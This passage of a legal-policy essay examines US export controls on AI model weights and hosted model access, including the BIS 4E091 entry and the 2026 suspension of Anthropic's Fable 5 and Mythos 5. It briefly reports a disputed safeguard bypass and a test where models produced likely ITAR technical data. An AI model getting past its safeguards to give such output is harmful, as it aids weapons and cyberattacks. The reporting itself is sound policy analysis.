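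Developers also deliberately choose what a model will discuss, what it will refuse and what tone it will take. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a social media company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts, even if software does the sorting. Defense Distributed quotes Justice Barrett's concurrence in that case, which said that an algorithm may simply carry out a person's expressive choice. But she doubted whether the same holds when people leave the judgement to an AI tool.

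Another argument is that banning a model could restrict its users' speech. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI output is speech, and that letting the government decide which answers a model may give would be worse than treating it as speech. Even if a file of weights expresses nothing, a ban on it could stop people from using it to read and write. The Supreme Court has struck down a special tax on newsprint and ink for a similar reason, although neither is speech. The argument about users seems the strongest because it doesn't require the weights themselves to express anything. It is weaker when people can easily use another model.

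### The case that they are functional

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that people use source code to express ideas, while weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a limit on transmitting weights is aimed at the dangerous capabilities they provide. Courts have repeatedly upheld such limits for source code, which is far more expressive than weights. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise conclude that weights should not receive First Amendment protection.

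In most commercial cases, the Third Circuit's questions favour the view that the First Amendment does not cover model weights. A company that sends its weights to a data centre abroad is installing a product, and nobody there needs to read them. A university group has a better claim if it publishes weights so that other researchers can study how the model represents ideas, because it is communicating with people who examine the file. The First Amendment could therefore cover a file when the university group publishes it but not when the company sends the same file abroad.

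In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The parents of a teenager who had died by suicide were suing the chatbot's maker, Character Technologies, which had argued that the First Amendment barred their claims. The ruling did not address model weights, but it weakens any argument that weights are speech because of what they produce.

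Even if courts decide that model weights are speech, a carefully written export control could survive. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law restricted speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and gave considerable weight to the government's national security concerns.

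Whether a law survived a free speech challenge would depend largely on how it identified dangerous models. Testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent measures danger better than setting a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. But the test depends on what the model says, so a challenger could argue for strict scrutiny, while a computation threshold has nothing to do with ideas. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Supreme Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

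### Licensing weights before courts decide

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections even so. With these protections, the government would act somewhat more slowly and with less discretion. Without them, a court that later found weights to be speech could strike down the whole system, as the Bernstein panel was ready to do with the encryption rules.

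Under *Freedman*, BIS would have a short deadline for deciding whether a developer could release a model, and would have to go to court and prove its case if it wanted to refuse. The Supreme Court requires fewer protections when a permit system does not depend on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it required clear standards and access to a court for park event permits, but did not make the city start the lawsuit. A licence based on training computation might qualify for these less strict rules.

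Ordinary export licensing would be hard to justify even under the lighter standard. BIS can refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, and Congress has exempted most of BIS's export control decisions from ordinary court review. A developer could bring a constitutional claim, but might wait years for an answer, as Defense Distributed did. An is-informed letter takes effect at once, so using one to stop a developer from publishing weights would look very much like a prior restraint.

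Private transfers are easier to control than publication. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes, partly because Americans remained free to speak and write independently on the same subjects. That reasoning would support requiring a licence to sell closed weights to a foreign military, or to teach its engineers to train a model, more readily than it would support a ban on posting weights publicly.

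## Model weights as a controlled item

The United States has written only one control list entry for the weights of general-purpose models, and it restricted private transfers but not publication. BIS created the entry, 4E091, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May BIS, by then under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule. The entry stayed on the list until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed it along with most of the rule that had created it, according to Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

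The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the 2025 rule, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), so there is no record of how 4E091 would have worked. The rule's text is still the most detailed attempt to decide which part of an AI system should fall under export law.

### Why BIS chose the weights

The entry was a small part of the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which mainly set worldwide limits on chip exports. BIS reasoned that a hostile government or terrorist group needs an advanced model's architecture, supporting code and weights to run it. The architecture and code were hard to protect because they were often "either publicly documented or subject to reverse engineering". But they produce meaningless output without the weights, and making new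 weights takes thousands of advanced chips. BIS hoped that controlling both weights and chips would stop adversaries from obtaining or training an advanced model.

The claim about chips is easy to check for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the entry began to apply. At 40 percent of its peak speed, a typical rate for large training runs, an Nvidia H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 30,000 H100s a little over three months.

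The claim about architecture and code is weaker. OpenAI stopped describing the architecture of its leading models in 2023, and BIS itself wrote that "proprietary algorithmic advances" let closed developers get more ability out of the same amount of computation. If so, some of the know-how was scarce too, and a rival who learned it would need fewer chips. BIS seems to have recognised this in its security conditions for data centres, which put proprietary training techniques in the same high confidentiality class as advanced weights, but it did not add the techniques to the control list. Weights were the easiest part of the system to define and the most immediately useful to a thief. That is a good reason to control them first, but it doesn't show that the rest could safely be left uncontrolled.

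BIS was also concerned that anyone who holds a model's weights can more easily remove its safeguards, which include training to refuse dangerous requests and often filters around the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes the same point about models that developers publish, and adds that nobody can recall them afterwards.

### A finished product filed under technology

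BIS classified model weights under 4E091, where the E marks the group for technology, which also includes blueprints and manufacturing recipes. This is odd, because a recipient can use weights as a finished product but does not learn from them how to train the next model. BIS also described AI models as software programs in the same rule.

Weights were classified as technology rather than software, most likely because they are not a sequence of instructions and so fit the definition of software badly. Technology can take any form, so weights fit that category more easily, although they are hardly "information necessary for" making or using another item on the list.

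Because BIS listed model weights as technology, under entry 4E091, rather than as software, it controlled the finished model without controlling the knowledge used to build it. Entry 4E001 covers the know-how required to develop or produce category 4 software, and 4D001 covers programs specially designed for developing much of that software. If BIS had listed weights as software, these entries would also have covered unpublished training recipes and specialised training code, unless BIS wrote an exception.

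Because BIS classified weights as technology, they also fell under the deemed export rule, which covers technology and source code but not compiled software. An American laboratory would have needed a licence to give a Chinese employee in San Francisco access to its weights, so BIS had to write an exception for employees.

### Counting to 10²⁶

The figure of 10²⁶ came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which made companies report larger training runs to the government. An article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, had predicted that any export controls on models would also depend on computing power.

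BIS explained how to count operations with a simple network of one layer and N weights. Running the network forward on one piece of data takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. Working backward to find out how to adjust each weight takes about twice as many, or 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes:

operations = 6 × N × D

For a language model, a piece of data is a token, which is a word or part of one. A model that uses a trillion weights for every token would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2024, has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. By outside estimates, training xAI's Grok 3, a closed model released in February 2025, took several times the threshold.

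Developers had to include fine-tuning and other later training in the total. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from a single AI model, the operations used to generate that data also counted. If that model's weights were unpublished, the operations used to train it counted as well.

This could have had a large effect on distillation. Suppose a company trains a small model with 10²⁴ operations, and a fifth of that training uses answers it has privately collected from a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The small model's official total is then more than 2 × 10²⁶, twice the threshold. BIS could therefore cover a copy that took far less computation to train than the original. But a company that buys answers through hosted access usually doesn't know how much computation went into the original, so it could not have calculated the total reliably.

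### Private training on top of a public model

The entry did not cover published weights. It also did not cover a model derived from published weights unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. BIS gave the fixed figure as 2 × 10²⁵ in its introduction to the rule, but the binding regulatory text has 2.5 × 10²⁵.

The text is less clear about what the 25 percent refers to. It points to a note that defines operations as all training, early and late, which suggests the combined total. Elsewhere in the rule, a similar limit for data centres uses the original model's training. The difference can matter for a published model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations:

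| Private training added | Combined total | Limit if 25% is of the original training | Limit if 25% is of the combined total | Controlled by 4E091? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.75 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.18 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.95 × 10²⁵ | Depends on the reading |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.25 × 10²⁵ | Yes, unless another exclusion applies |

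The company that adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations ends up with a private model above the 10²⁶ threshold and needs no licence to export it. If it had trained an identical model from scratch, it would have needed a licence. BIS accepted this because it wanted users of open models to be able to adapt them.

### Who could receive controlled weights

Exporting controlled weights required a licence for every country in the world. BIS then created an exception for companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The exception depended on where the recipient's ultimate parent company was based as well as on where the data centre was. For an American developer sending weights from California, it worked like this:

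| Destination of the weights | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| A German company's data centre in Germany | No licence if the site met the security conditions |
| The developer's own data centre in Singapore | No licence if the site met the security conditions |
| A Singaporean company in Singapore | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| A data centre in Germany with a Singaporean parent company | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
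| A Chinese company anywhere | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| A public website | No licence |

The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad. BIS extended its existing rule on foreign products made with American equipment by treating a data centre as a kind of factory. If the data centre's main components included advanced chips subject to the EAR, so were the weights produced there. A French developer that trained a closed model in France on Nvidia chips could therefore have needed an American licence to send it to a customer in Brazil.

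BIS was much more lenient with employees. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), waived the licence for showing weights to permanent regular employees of companies from the United States and the 18 allies, whatever the employee's nationality. A Chinese engineer employed by a San Francisco laboratory could thus work with its weights, although the laboratory could not send them to a Singaporean bank. Visiting researchers and most short-term contractors did not qualify.

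The security conditions for data centres abroad restricted access based on employment history instead of nationality. Operators were not to give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government or armed forces of China or another arms-embargoed country, and had to scrutinise people who had worked for companies from those countries more closely. This resembles the review of foreign ties that Norman Augustine's committee recommended for deemed exports in 2007.

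Other conditions dealt with theft. The weights had to be on machines that held no other organisation's data, and an outside assessor had to check the site's general security every year. Operators had to limit how quickly information could leave through any connection to the weights. If the permitted rate was high enough to extract the whole model within six months, the connection had to go through a narrow, closely reviewed interface. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Somebody could copy it in six months at about 127 kilobytes a second, which is slower than most home internet connections.

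The same exposure to the internet makes hosted models useful, and BIS put no new limit on it. Foreign customers could still send requests to the most advanced American models, because BIS wanted them to have the benefits of a model without a copy of its weights.

### Encrypted copies abroad

Storing a backup of model weights in another country does not necessarily count as an export. Since 2016, the EAR have not treated sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad as an export if it remains encrypted end to end. The encryption must meet a federal standard or be equally effective, and no third party may have the means to decrypt the file. The owner must not deliberately store the file in Russia or in an arms-embargoed country such as China. The sender and the intended recipient can be the same company, as with a backup.

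An American developer could therefore have put an encrypted copy of a controlled model on a rented server in Brazil without a licence. To run the model there, someone would have had to decrypt the weights in Brazil, because the chips need the actual numbers for their calculations. The encryption rule would no longer have applied once the weights were decrypted. Giving a Brazilian company the decryption key would have required the same authorisation as giving it the weights.

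Some recent chips decrypt data inside a protected area that the data centre's operator cannot read, and it is unclear whether weights there would still count as end-to-end encrypted. The answer could matter a great deal to companies that rent foreign data centres, because the encryption rule otherwise helps them only with backups and transfers. Data centres that BIS had approved in advance had less freedom because they had promised to store controlled weights only at qualifying sites, with no exception for encrypted copies.

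### Computation as a measure of ability

BIS called training computation "a reasonable proxy" for performance, citing evidence that more computation generally gives a better model if the architecture stays the same. But developers keep improving their architectures and training methods. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years, or 1.25 × 10²⁵. The researchers' range of 5 to 14 months per halving gives roughly 4 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵. A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ operations would not cover such a model anywhere in that range.

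For example, on 20 January 2025, one week after the rule took effect, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best closed models, on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek reported that the base model used 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one thirtieth of the threshold. Part of R1's strength came from a longer chain of reasoning before each answer. This reasoning uses computation when the model runs, which the count in 4E091 did not include.

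Computation has advantages as a legal test because developers plan it before training begins and can calculate it from records they already keep. A test of dangerous abilities requires an existing model, and it may miss abilities that appear when somebody uses the model in a new way. BIS also said it would consider better measures as they became available. These are good reasons to use computation to decide which models officials should examine, but weaker reasons to use it to decide which models need a licence, particularly when BIS planned to presume denial for most of the world.

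### One leak is enough

BIS defended that presumption by pointing out that a terrorist group with the weights could have "permanent access to the full range of capabilities of that model". The group could copy the file with ordinary computers, and officials would struggle to stop the copies from spreading. Running a large model still takes expensive chips, but far fewer than training it, and people can rent them.

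Weights therefore cannot be called back once they are transferred, which also worried the Bucy panel about know-how, and they give their owner a new ability straight away, as a machine tool does. However, a stolen model stays at the level it had when it was stolen, while its developer moves on to the next one. The thief has permanent access to the model, but the advantage it gives over everyone else shrinks as newer models become public.

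A licence requirement also does little to prevent theft, because thieves would ignore it. BIS tried to address this with security conditions, but they applied to copies held abroad under the rule's special permissions. The rule set no security standard for the original weights in an American data centre, where a hacker could steal the same file.

*Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) argues that controls on software, data and other intangible goods have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods. The encryption programs of the 1990s support this view, but the people who wrote them wanted them to spread, while the owners of closed models spend heavily to keep them secret. A control on closed weights would mostly require companies to do what they already want to do, which makes it easier to enforce but less necessary.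 It would matter most when a company had a commercial reason to hand over the weights, for instance to win a contract with a foreign government that insisted on running the model on its own computers.

### Why published weights stayed outside

BIS gave several reasons for not controlling open-weight models. It knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best of them less powerful than the best closed models. It also thought their benefits outweighed their risks for now. Independent researchers could study their safety, and small companies could build products that the large developers lacked the expertise to make, such as specialised translation tools.

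This followed the position of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency. In a July 2024 report on open-weight models, the agency had concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act.

There was also a political reason, according to an essay in Just Security, a law and policy journal. California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, had met intense opposition partly because it covered open models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. After DeepSeek's success, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban the export of AI models to China and the import of Chinese ones, including open models.

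The exclusion had the same odd effect as the EAR's treatment of published chip designs. An American developer could have published its best model for the whole world, China included, without a licence, but would have needed one to send it privately to a bank in Singapore. BIS stated explicitly that none of the conditions for approved data centres prevented the intentional publication of weights, data or code. BIS was relying on the commercial value of secrecy to keep the strongest models closed. It also avoided the most difficult constitutional question, because a ban on publication would have invited a free speech challenge.

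### Foreign models and the test of availability

A control achieves little if foreign buyers can get something equally good elsewhere. Congress stated in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources are generally less effective. Under the EAR's formal test, an item has "foreign availability" if a country can actually get something of comparable quality from a non-American source, in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective.

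Companies can ask BIS to apply that test and remove a control. But the test was designed for items controlled for national security reasons, and BIS had controlled 4E091 for regional stability instead, so a developer probably could not have used it.

Anyone can copy an open-weight model, so the dispute would be about quality rather than quantity. In June 2026, BIS temporarily required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreigners access to two of its models. The next day, according to an essay in Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and use it. The timing was good marketing, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was comparable to the two models BIS had restricted.

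Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS intended to exempt any closed model weaker than the best published one, since nobody would have much reason to steal it. The threshold was the number of operations developers would need to match the best published model using the most efficient published methods. If that number was 3 × 10²⁶, closed models trained with fewer operations would no longer need a licence. The best published model could be Chinese, so a Chinese developer could have loosened the American control by publishing a stronger model.

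This works when open models improve because their developers use more computation, but fails when they improve through efficiency. DeepSeek's base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and its developer had described its methods publicly, so matching it took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations would have remained under control even if DeepSeek's was better, because the legal text compared amounts of computation, not the models themselves. BIS did provide that later improvements in efficiency would not lower the figure for matching an open model, but that provision would not have raised the figure above 10²⁶.

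Foreign availability has become a stronger objection since then. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. It cites a British government estimate that the leading ones trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber ability. A control on closed weights can protect roughly that lead. The lead could be worth protecting if defenders used the time to fix the software flaws that a new model can find. The same burden would be harder to justify for a general office assistant.

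The supply of Chinese models is not guaranteed either. In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on AI. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, interprets this as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply, although it isn't doing so now. A cutoff could keep future models in China, but people abroad would still have the ones they had already downloaded.

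### Where a control could still reach open weights

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The law provides a few possible chokepoints. The government could restrict private transfers of the weights before publication. It can also restrict the chips on which others train or run models, and the help that Americans give to particular foreign projects. Unlike anonymous downloads of a public file, all of these involve an identifiable company or person who can apply for a licence.

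Punishing the developer of a published model is less direct than controlling the model's weights. In 2026 the Trump administration considered adding the Chinese developer Moonshot AI to the Entity List and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

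An Entity List entry could make it harder for Moonshot to buy American chips and so delay its next model, but Americans could still download the current one. Liability for hosting would affect more users, because many businesses rent access to open models instead of running them. Others would run the models on their own computers.

### What covers weights now

With 4E091 gone, no entry on the control list names the weights of general-purpose AI models. Published weights are outside the EAR. Unpublished weights that are in the United States or of American origin are still subject to the EAR, whether officials regard them as software or as technology. Since no entry describes them, most are probably EAR99 and need no licence for most destinations.

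Weights for a model built specifically to guide a missile would probably fall under ITAR. Category 4 also covers products specially designed to generate or deliver "intrusion software", roughly programs that defeat a computer's defences. A model trained solely for that purpose might be covered, but a general-purpose model that is good at hacking probably would not.

EAR99 items still need a licence for Iran or North Korea, for most organisations on the Entity List, and for end uses such as chemical weapons or Chinese military intelligence. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single developer through an is-informed letter, as it did in June 2026. Otherwise, an American company could probably send the weights of its best model to an ordinary commercial firm in China without a licence, even though it would need one to ship the advanced chips that run the model.

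In its November 2026 rule, BIS kept its claim to worldwide authority over foreign-made advanced chips that depend on American technology, and it added limits on Chinese companies' remote use of computing power. The main barrier to the spread of model weights is now the developers' wish to keep them secret.

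## Remote use of a model and the answers it gives

A developer can keep a model's weights secret and still let people worldwide use the model. The Commerce Department had never required a licence for this kind of access until 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic to get one before letting any foreign person use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement lasted less than three weeks. Lawyers still disagree about whether using a model on somebody else's computer is an export.

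### The order against Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so capable at hacking that the company gave it only to selected partners. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic let officials preview its next model, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It released Fable 5 to the public about a week after the order and kept a related model, Mythos 5, for restricted use.

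Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It took effect immediately because it was an is-informed letter. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that the letter required an individual licence for any export, re-export or transfer of either model, including deemed exports, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign staff, except green card holders and others whom the EAR do not count as foreign persons.

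Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a message every minute, and he recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, also lost access.

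The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of what had happened. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the version given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that it could make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and, by Sacks's account, Anthropic refused. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours ...", as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern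 would use the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company said officials had told it, only verbally, about a narrow bypass that worked in particular circumstances. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. It added that before the launch, testers including the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic conceded that somebody would probably find one eventually, since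 no developer could yet make a model fully resistant. It argued that recalling models over narrow findings would stop new releases across the industry.

The two accounts differ mainly over how much the bypass enabled, and outsiders cannot settle that because the government has not published its assessment. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's view in an open letter. Because other models have the same ability, withdrawing one company's models would leave attackers with alternatives, although the ability could still be harmful. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Some observers suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already challenging in court the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

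### How the order ended

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations named in an annex, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing a new BIS evaluation of the diversion risk, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

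Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The Atlantic Council notes that Anthropic would also offer Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. The government therefore kept a say in who used Mythos 5 after it dropped the licence requirement.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said they had not reviewed this letter and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order, he replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the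 Commerce Department, does such evaluations.

Nobody has tested the order fully in court. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. It depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. Its complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Legion argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that authorizes the EAR.

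Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so Legion no longer needed a judge to restore its access. A court can still decide such a case if the government might repeat what it did, but there seems to be no published ruling in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*.

### Does a user's question export the model?

The order was lawful as applied to ordinary users only if BIS had authority over the models, answering a user's question counted as exporting or releasing them, and the powers cited in the letter extended to foreigners everywhere. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines each point and concludes that the order's legal basis was "novel and uncertain".

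BIS's authority over the models themselves is the easiest to defend. An is-informed letter can cover an unlisted item if the item is subject to the EAR, as unpublished weights of American origin are. It seems doubtful that wide use of Fable 5 qualified it for the exemption for published software, though the essay suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the exemption on that basis. Anthropic had made the model's answers widely available but had never let the public copy the model.

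It is much harder to show that a user's question exports the model. The letter covered sending or taking the models out of the United States and releasing them to foreign persons inside the country. But a Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Under BIS's 2016 rule, a release has to reveal controlled technology, and potential access is not enough.

BIS had taken the same position on remote software for years. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes several advisory opinions on companies that ran commercial software on an American server and let foreigners use it over the internet. BIS said this was not an export so long as the users could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A hosted model fits that description closely unless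 an answer contains controlled technology.

The weights are different. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export controls because they are "the actual technology item itself". An Anthropic engineer on a temporary visa who works directly with the weights probably does receive controlled technology, although a control limited to such staff might shut out some of the people needed to repair the safeguards. The choice between controlling access and controlling weights would have affected people as follows:

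| Person | Licence needed if access is an export? | Licence needed if only a transfer of weights counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa, working with the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Colleague with a green card doing the same work | No | No |
| German student in Boston using the app | Yes | No |
| Legion's programmer in Canada | Yes | No |
| American tourist using the app in Paris | Probably, because the service crosses the border | No |

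The government's best reply is that distillation can eventually give a foreign rival much of what the weights would, so answering enough questions amounts to releasing the model. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories distill its models.

The Harvard essay argues that the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's replies count as a release of weights, just as the possibility of recovering source code from object code does not make object code count as a release of source code. The deemed export rule leaves object code out even though a foreign programmer can sometimes work backwards from a compiled program to something like its source code, a process that is slow and incomplete.

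That comparison is strong for the student in Boston but weaker for the programmer in Canada, because sending object code abroad is an export. The comparison also involves a recipient who holds a copy of the program, whereas a hosted user receives only answers. Distillation does not copy the weights themselves, and it takes a great many questions, so it is a much better reason to limit customers who buy answers in bulk to build a competitor than to ban someone from asking for help with a letter.

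### Could the cited powers cover every foreigner?

The letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. 50 U.S.C. 4817, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

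Most foreigners have no connection to Chinese or Russian military intelligence. To include them under section 744.22, the government would have to argue that anyone might pass access on. Someone in Moscow can use an account in Berlin, and the provider may not notice. But the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that an American can forward answers just as easily. The letter also didn't explain how military intelligence agencies would use the models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says earlier is-informed letters typically concerned particular foreign customers, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

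Section 4817 is not limited to a few countries, and it expressly allows BIS to impose an interim control by informing a person that a licence is required. But it applies only to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. BIS asked for comments in 2018 on a list of candidates that included AI, but asking whether to control a broad field does not identify a technology within it. Kessler's testimony that no interagency review preceded the letter does not rule out section 4817, because agencies could have identified the technology earlier, though the government would have to show that they did.

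Other laws might have suited a ban on services better. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Treasury Department already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But the Act protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and Legion raised this point in its complaint. The Act also has no equivalent of an is-informed letter. The Harvard essay also discusses an existing emergency order on information technology, but says it was designed mainly for imports from foreign adversaries.

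Some lawyers are more sympathetic to the government. In the comment *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, finds its case persuasive because export law has always covered intangible technology and because officials who fear a dangerous release have reason to stop it first and examine the details later. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautions that judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. That deference helps the government most on how dangerous the bypass was, and less on what "release" means, because BIS had explained the term in a way that weighs against the government's reading.

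### When one answer is controlled technology

The government could also make an argument that doesn't depend on the model leaving its server. An answer can itself be technology under the EAR, whoever or whatever wrote it. Suppose an engineer in Shanghai asks an American model how to fix a fault in making an advanced chip, and the model produces an unpublished technique that gets the chip past the threshold in 3A090. The engineer would have received the whole answer, which would probably be 3E001 technology.

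Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers answers that help with controlled hacking tools, and that this was part of the government's concern about Anthropic's models. Whether it could justify blocking all foreign access would then depend on how well the company's filters stopped such answers. The Harvard essay objects that the letter named the models but no particular answers or controlled items. The answers officials feared also did not exist yet, so access to them was only potential.

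The Law Reform Institute, a legal research group, tested whether models can produce controlled information. It worked with an expert who had helped the State Department decide which items fall under ITAR. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of military items. The questions were straightforward, and the testers did not try to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*.

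The Institute describes this as a proof of concept. Nobody built the items to check the answers, and the test did not measure how often an ordinary user would get such an answer. The test also used the military rules, which cover more information than the EAR do. Most entries on the dual-use list cover only "required" technology, so the EAR would not control a sound general explanation of radar, even if every radar engineer needs to know it. But models now on sale are more capable than those of a year or two ago, so the proportion of useful answers has probably grown.

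Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item abroad. A user in China who asks a model a question is the recipient. The Law Reform Institute concludes that the exporter is most plausibly the company that built the model and gave the user access. Civil penalties do not require intent, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model into answering.

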